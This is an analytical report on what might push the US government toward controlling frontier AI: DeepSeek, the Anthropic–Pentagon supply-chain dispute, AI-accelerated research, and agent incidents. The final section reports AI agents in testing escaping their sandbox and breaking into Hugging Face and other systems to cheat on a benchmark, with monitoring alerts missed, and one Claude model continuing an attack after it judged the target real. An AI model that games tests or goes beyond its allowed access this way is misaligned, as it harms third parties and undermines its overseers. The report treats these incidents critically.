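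A theft would be more likely to change who controls AI if it were sudden, if officials could prove who did it, and if it involved a model they already considered dangerous. A model like Mythos would meet the last condition. Even then, compulsory clearances and government guards are more likely than a government research project.

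## Military use and demonstrations

People who expect a shock to push the US government into taking over AI often have one of three triggers in mind. A rival country might publicly achieve something that alarms Americans, which many call a "Sputnik moment". Combat or a military exercise might prove that AI decides who wins. Or the armed forces might come to depend on a private supplier that sets its own terms. Each has happened in some form since January 2025, though the evidence that AI has decided a battle is thin. Only the dispute over a supplier's terms led officials to threaten to force an American AI company to comply.

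### The reaction to DeepSeek

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, one of the best reasoning models of the time, on math and programming tests, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had also reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model, excluding earlier research and chip purchases. The following Monday, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

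The policies that followed gave no security agency power over an American developer. The Navy and the state of Texas, among others, told their staff not to use DeepSeek's products. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but that summer it agreed to let sales resume. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration promised faster permits for data centers and fewer rules for developers. It also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI reported that autumn that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security.

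It is hard to say how much of this R1 caused. Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order on the day R1 came out, before the US government had reacted to it. A government can respond to a rival's success by directing its own industry or by regulating it less, and this administration already preferred to regulate less.

Sputnik led to two new federal agencies within a year, but it was more frightening than R1 because the rocket that launched it could carry a warhead to an American city. R1 mainly threatened the profits of American companies, which could download it and study its methods. It also caught up with American models without passing them. A Chinese model that clearly beat the best American ones, especially at hacking, would be a better test of this trigger. In the AI Futures Project's scenario with three rival companies, the president forces a sale of computing power only after China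 has overtaken the United States.

### Frontier models in military operations

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The best-known case is the January 3, 2026, operation in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the court press coverage of its technology's role in the raid. Claude also ran in Maven, software from the contractor Palantir that helps commanders combine intelligence and choose targets.

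These uses show that the armed forces found frontier models useful in wartime, but not that a model determined the outcome of any operation. No public evidence establishes what Claude contributed to the Maduro raid, or whether the raid would have failed without it. A model that summarizes intelligence faster may help a great deal, but outsiders cannot separate its effect from that of the pilots, spies and planners.

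Everyday use looks less impressive. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who pays for Claude at home and uses it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, did not let this official build agents or connect the AI to email. For such users, the main obstacle is the department's own software, which taking over an AI company would not fix.

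Mythos reportedly broke into the NSA's classified systems, though no agency has confirmed this. Of the demonstrations, this break-in is the most likely to have affected control of a model. If the report is true, the exercise probably alarmed officials because the model threatened their own networks, whereas a model that helps American forces win gives them a reason to buy more of it.

### A command for buying and using drones

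The Pentagon's largest organizational response to AI in warfare is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, as the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command directs forces from several armed services, and this one would unite the military's scattered drone programs under a four-star officer. Each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

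A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to build the Autonomous Warfare Command. In a memo of November 30, the team's leaders promised to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, send Trump a choice of commander by January 7, and begin operating by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

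The plan is mostly about procurement. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a procurement model that gives front-line troops more say over what to buy and measures success by how quickly a working product reaches them. The memo refers to cheap unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with inexpensive ones. The published plans don't give the command a say over how OpenAI or Google trains, secures or releases AI models.

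So far, demonstrations have led the American government to buy more AI and to reorganize the offices that buy it. Purchasing can still lead to control indirectly, because a supplier's terms matter more to the armed forces as they rely more on its model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over Anthropic's terms.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon went well for more than a year. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. National-security users got special versions of Claude called Claude Gov. Their contracts allowed work that ordinary customers could not do, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited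 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

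Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly technical reasons, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons that kill without human involvement, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so restricting surveillance to "lawful" uses was not enough. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

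The Pentagon objected to a company limiting what the armed forces may lawfully do. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, had more specific complaints:

- At a meeting in December 2025, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit.
- An Anthropic executive later asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made Michael doubt whether the company would keep the software working.
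- A future version might behave differently because of how Anthropic trained it.

Anthropic called the episode with the contractor a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before any sanctions that the company did not object to that use. The limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude, and it had no technical means to enforce the limits or shut down a model it had already delivered.

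The Pentagon has the better argument about who should decide military policy, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. But its demand went further than that principle requires, because a supplier that openly declines certain work leaves the decision with the government, which can hire another supplier.

### The threat to compel, and the blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without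 the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the designation on March 3, under two laws.

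Taken literally, the ban on contractors could have ruined Anthropic, because Amazon and Microsoft supply much of its computing power and also work for the Pentagon. In early March, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explained that investors were not very worried because the law seemed to reach only the use of Claude in military contracts. A market on Anthropic's future value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion but recovered within days. The blog roughly estimated that about 5% of the company's business came from government contracts and perhaps another 5% from other military contractors.

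Officials did not carry out the Defense Production Act threat, but it was the closest any military dispute has come to the fifth level of control (joint management), because the government would have dictated the terms on which a company supplied its main product. The blacklisting, by contrast, cut ties with the company and reduced what officials could learn about its models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had been testing Claude, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

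The break was also incomplete. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close". In April the NSA began using Mythos.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., on March 9, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

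Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael. She also found that the government's lawyers had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The only remaining reason was distrust, based largely on Anthropic's public criticism. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

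Lin also thought the Defense Production Act threat undercut the official story, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security a few days before officials called it a danger. This is good evidence that Hegseth did not expect deliberate sabotage. It is weaker evidence against a fear of dependence, because a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, which is the usual reason for wanting control over one.

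On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's motives did not matter. The company has no kill switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the military cannot keep using an old version forever. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, on the grounds that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

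Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deceptive or subversive acts and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to about the technology. Lin was right that Anthropic cannot alter a model already running on military systems, and the majority was right that the company can change the next one. But the Pentagon can test each new version before using it, and if retraining alone makes a supplier a risk, then every AI company is a risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the oral argument in May. That description applies equally to Claude's replacements.

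As of late November 2026, the designation under the 2018 law still stood, though Lin had set aside the other. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels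 that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Lin also accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, so an Anthropic victory would not require it to buy Claude. The litigation matters more for other companies, because it will settle how severely the government can punish a company that refuses its terms.

### A trigger the forecasts left out

None of the six forecasts compared earlier names a dispute over terms of use as a trigger. The officials in them mostly fear what AI might do, or what China might do with it. Hegseth, by contrast, objected that an American company would not let him use its AI as he wished. The president in *AI 2027* also turns to the Defense Production Act, but he uses it against companies that trail in the race, and the leading company accepts each new clause in its defense contract.

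Seth Herd's argument about informal control only partly fits the dispute. He expects companies that rely on the government to agree to its requests, but Anthropic gave up a contract worth up to $200 million. This was probably easier because the government provided only a small share of its revenue. Leung's comparison of aerospace and software companies also supports this explanation.

The dispute gave the Pentagon some control over how models are used. Hegseth's order requires the "any lawful use" clause in all of its AI contracts, and suppliers have seen what can happen if they refuse it. Trump's June memorandum on military AI addressed a related worry across all suppliers with a rule against disabling systems that American forces depend on. The companies still decide what to build and how to sell it to everyone else. It is unclear how much the other suppliers conceded. Astral Codex Ten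 considered OpenAI's contract substantially similar to the one Anthropic had wanted, while Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

### Why several suppliers make a takeover less likely

If the only company able to supply a model the armed forces needed refused their terms, officials would have to give in, do without the model or compel the company, but with several suppliers they can switch. Michael said that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models, and that it had moved all of the work on Maven months earlier. He also said users there preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but the Pentagon did move the work.

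Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading company changes so often. A government that seized one company would be betting on that company to stay ahead. The government would also have to run the company, and might lose the researchers who made it worth seizing. By buying from several companies, the Pentagon gets whichever model is best at the time, and investors bear most of the cost when a company falls behind.

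Competition does more to prevent a takeover than to protect a company's independence. Hegseth could be harsh with Anthropic because he had other suppliers, and each remaining supplier knows that its rivals would replace it.

Switching suppliers also takes time. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days from March 5 to remove Anthropic's products and missed that deadline, which fell on about September 1. During a war, a delay of half a year could lead a government to compel the developer rather than replace it.

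Having other suppliers also stops helping the government if one company moves far ahead. The NSA's use of Mythos within weeks of the ban suggests that officials will return to a supplier they have denounced if it offers something the others lack. In that case officials negotiated, and Anthropic was willing to make a deal. Suppliers could also start refusing the same uses. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. If their employers adopted Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have no comparable American supplier to switch to, and the Defense Production Act would be a more serious option than it was in February.

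## AI that speeds up AI research

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because several companies make comparable models. That might change if AI did most of the work of improving AI, since the company with the best model would then also have the best researchers. Many forecasts, including *AI 2027*, treat this as the decisive trigger, partly because it could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two companies are six months apart and AI doubles only the leader's pace. Over the next year, the leader makes two years of progress at the old pace and the rival makes one, so the gap grows from six months to 18.

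Faster research would also bring forward every other dangerous ability. A government that expected to deal with hacking first and biological weapons some years later might face both at once. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months. It adds that AI developers watch for this partly because it could affect national security.

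The argument about leads depends on rivals not speeding up too. OpenAI reports large gains of its own, and the Pentagon says the leading company still changes often. So far, automated research does not seem to have given anyone a lasting lead.

### From faster research to faster progress

The progress multiplier in *AI 2027* compares the speed of algorithmic research with and without AI help. With a multiplier of 3, a year's work takes four months. The multiplier includes the time experiments take to run, so an AI that writes code three times as fast does not by itself produce a multiplier of 3.

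Overall progress speeds up by less than algorithmic progress because, according to the scenario, about half of overall progress comes from computing power. Suppose a company ordinarily gains two units of progress a year, one from algorithms and one from computing power. With a multiplier of 10, it gains ten units from algorithms and still one from computing power, for a total of 11, or five and a half times the ordinary pace. By the same arithmetic, doubling overall progress takes a multiplier of 3.

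Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar figure, 2.5 to 3, and then asks how much faster the researchers must be working. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone has a limited effect. In a simple model where labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so tripling that progress would require researchers to work nine times as fast. Faster researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that doubling overall progress now takes a tenfold speed-up in labor, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

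A high multiplier may not last. *AI 2027* gives the example of a model whose training cost halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research hit diminishing returns. Researchers also disagree about whether a shortage of chips would stop the process earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks the shortage might not matter until late in the process. Epoch AI replies that if research needs both thinking and computing power, extra thinking stops helping once the chips run out. The answer depends on how far better ideas can substitute for experiments, which nobody has yet tested at high multipliers.

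### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast this is happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

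METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, maintained by Epoch AI, that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

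Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Benchmarks also favor tasks that a computer can grade. METR cautions that "messy" work, which is harder to define, may not have sped up as much (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

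METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

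This estimate can be roughly converted to the multiplier used in *AI 2027*. If overall progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.6. The scenario has a multiplier of about 2 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027. On this measure Anthropic is slightly ahead of the scenario, although the AI Futures Project judged in the summer that events were behind it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic several months ahead and notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

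Outsiders cannot check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. Midway through the work, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

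The redactions have a reasonable purpose, since a detailed account of what speeds up research would help every competitor, including Chinese ones. A government could still get the details by reading the full version in private. But METR's high-access study covers only one company, which agreed to it, so officials who wanted to know whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind was moving faster would have no similar study to read.

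### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated research that the company can meet in two ways. It could have a model that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before. The baseline is the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to more acceleration.

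Anthropic reported in the prospectus for its share sale that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

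A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one covers only that model, while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much they will speed up its work, or when.

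Anthropic's models may have been close to the threshold for months. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same question, partly because the staff survey behind it was weak evidence.

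Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to taking steps itself. It plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for insider threats from people or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research, more thorough alignment tests of its models, and outside review of its risk reports. Its policy includes tougher recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. As with its thresholds for biological weapons, the company decides when it has met the threshold and what to do next.

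### Other measures of research automation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed public figures on what its models do in research:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times the 2024 level, second quarter of 2026 |
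| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| How often the model's next step beat the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training code four times faster, so the models are far better than people at this narrow task. The last row comes closer to measuring research judgment, but Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A score above 50% therefore doesn't mean the model generally has better judgment than the researchers.

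Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and some of the code is for jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what the rise implies about the speed of research, though some colleagues disagree with the assumptions. If coding and other work had each taken half of an engineer's time, and every project needed both in fixed proportions, faster coding alone could at most have doubled the output of code. So either the other work sped up too, or engineers now do projects that need more code.

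In March, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By November, staff were informally reporting about twelve times as much, which Cotra notes is close to the tenfold figure from the calculation above. METR's earlier research found that people judge such gains poorly, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

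In one experiment, Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. A group of AI agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

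OpenAI's account is similar. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days' work for each day its human researchers do. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with such figures, and that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI's November follow-up tracks code, experiments and the company's own capability index, and describes the agents' performance as uneven.

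Google DeepMind seems to have published nothing comparable. Its parent, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code, but that figure covers the whole business and is weak evidence about AI research.

Outside tests may become less useful as models improve. According to Anthropic's summary of METR's tests, in March 2024 Claude could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and two years later it could complete tasks that take them 12 hours. Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

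### What the government did

No agency appears to have taken control of anything or announced a new rule because of METR's estimate or Anthropic's filing. Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. The executive order of June 2026 defines covered frontier models by hacking ability alone, so a model could do most of a company's research and not be covered, although a model that good at programming would probably also hack well.

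On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and warned that AI's ability to build its successors could grow faster than people's ability to control it. He also wanted outside evaluators inside the leading labs, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported. OpenAI's chief scientist also hoped for a slowdown. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reporting, led by the United States.

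In the spring, a company's warning about hacking led to an executive order within two months. Warnings about AI that speeds up AI research have had no comparable effect so far, though less time has passed. Unlike a model that can hack banks, faster research does not yet threaten anyone in particular. The warnings also come from companies racing to do what they warn about, which makes it easier for officials to dismiss them. Mowshowitz backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the evidence that the public report leaves out.

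### The Senate bill that mentions nationalization

On September 29, 2025, before any of this evidence existed, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. A company that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

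The program would also have to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The energy secretary would send Congress a plan within 360 days and update it every year. This would not authorize a takeover, and Congress would presumably have to pass another law to nationalize anything.

The bill's broad definition of superintelligence covers AI that can work by itself for long stretches, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. Forecasters would usually call AI that only matches people AGI, not superintelligence. Officials could therefore have to consider nationalization years before AI reaches what forecasters call superintelligence, or only months before if research speeds up enough.

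The senators chose the Energy Department over both CAISI and the NSA. The department is civilian but can run the classified tests that the bill requires. The bill is close to the law that Congress passes after the hospital deaths in the AI Futures Project's scenario with three rival companies.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and there is no public sign that it has advanced since. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

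The bill would also fit this trigger poorly. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a generally favorable analysis, points out that companies would not have to disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally. The bill may let officials learn a little more than that, because it counts anyone who starts a large training run as a developer and lets the secretary ask developers for information. But the secretary would have to know what to ask for. The computing threshold is also a weakness, because better algorithms produce the same ability with less computing power. The faster AI improves algorithms, the sooner dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and the secretary could not change the definition without a vote in Congress.

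### A trigger with no obvious date

Research speeds up gradually, unlike a theft or an accident, which happens on a particular day. The estimated multiplier for Anthropic rose from at least 1.5 in late September to about 1.9 in early November. The figure of 2 that Anthropic chose is a round number and doesn't mark any particular change. In *AI 2027*, officials react to the pace of research only when the multiplier reaches 25, and the scenario doesn't explain why they act then rather than at 10 or 50.

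An official who wanted to act on a speedup in AI progress would also have to defend a technical judgment about its size. The estimate depends on the baseline, the benchmarks and whether to include other companies' models, and reasonable choices give anything from hardly any acceleration to almost a tripling. A president can explain a stolen model to the public in a sentence, but would find it much harder to justify taking over a company because an index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

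Outsiders also can't see much of the change. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to defend once Anthropic's internal models are included. Even Anthropic, which has all the data, admits it recognized an earlier acceleration only after it happened.

The tools that the government used in 2026 would not do much about it either. Export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from customers, but a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research. An order like the one in June could hinder that research by barring foreign employees. To control its pace, though, officials would need a say in what the company trains and how it uses its chips. That is joint management, the fifth level of control, and the government would attempt it without having established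 the fourth.

Congress could give officials a date by setting a threshold in law and requiring companies to report when they expect to cross it. A company could also give them one by announcing something that anyone can understand, such as the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028. Anthropic's filing of November 10 was a dated public statement that a company had crossed a line for AI-driven research, and it led to no visible response. But the statement was a few sentences in a long document for investors, and it described an expectation.

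Faster research may therefore be more an underlying cause of government control than its trigger. It could produce a model that breaks into military networks, or put one company far ahead of the rest, and officials would then respond to the break-in or the dependence on a single supplier. In either case, forecasts that name research speed as the trigger would be wrong about what officials were reacting to, though right about the underlying cause.

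## Major incidents and loss of control over AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organizations. Ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House under which they police themselves. Forecasters often expect accidents like these to put the government in charge of frontier AI.

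### How an accident could shift control

Bad test results worry specialists, but after an accident, victims and their representatives demand action. Authority then tends to go to a body that can act immediately, even if another would be better suited. If an AI agent were out of control in hospital networks, officials would turn to whoever had the staff, legal power and skill to stop it. The NSA has the skill, and if it led the emergency response, it might keep some of that role afterward, because few people would want to dismantle an arrangement that had just worked.

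Bodies other than security agencies can also act fast, though. The developer can often switch off its agent before any official intervenes. Courts can make the developer pay for the damage, and Congress can give new powers to a civilian regulator, as it did with airport screening after September 11. Who responds depends largely on the victim, since a startup would report a hack to the police, but the Defense Department is already responsible for military networks.

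### The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents broke into other companies' systems while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack with reduced safeguards. In mid-July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

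The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for answers on other companies' systems, although nobody had told them to. This did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI's monitoring caught the agents on July 19, and the company publicly disclosed the incident two days later. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to catch the problem. Staff had seen an agent reach the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but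 on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into real systems, in one case as early as April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code from a model ran on 15 outside computers. Anthropic found the cases on July 23 and 24, sent notices to the victims on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

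Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. Anthropic therefore considers the cases closer to an operational failure than a model failure. That seems fair for most of the runs, but less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company after concluding that it was real. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

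Britain's AI Security Institute later reported another case from its own tests, for which it had deliberately given the models internet access, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Meta disclosed an incident in August, and Anthropic later reported a fourth. OpenAI and Anthropic also admitted that the original incidents had gone further than they first said, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

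Experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. If they are right, the obvious remedy is better engineering at the companies, which is unlikely to require an intelligence agency. OpenAI was more alarmed, calling the incident a "warning shot", locking away the research model's weights and delaying training runs for its most advanced models.

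### Congress turns mostly to civilian departments

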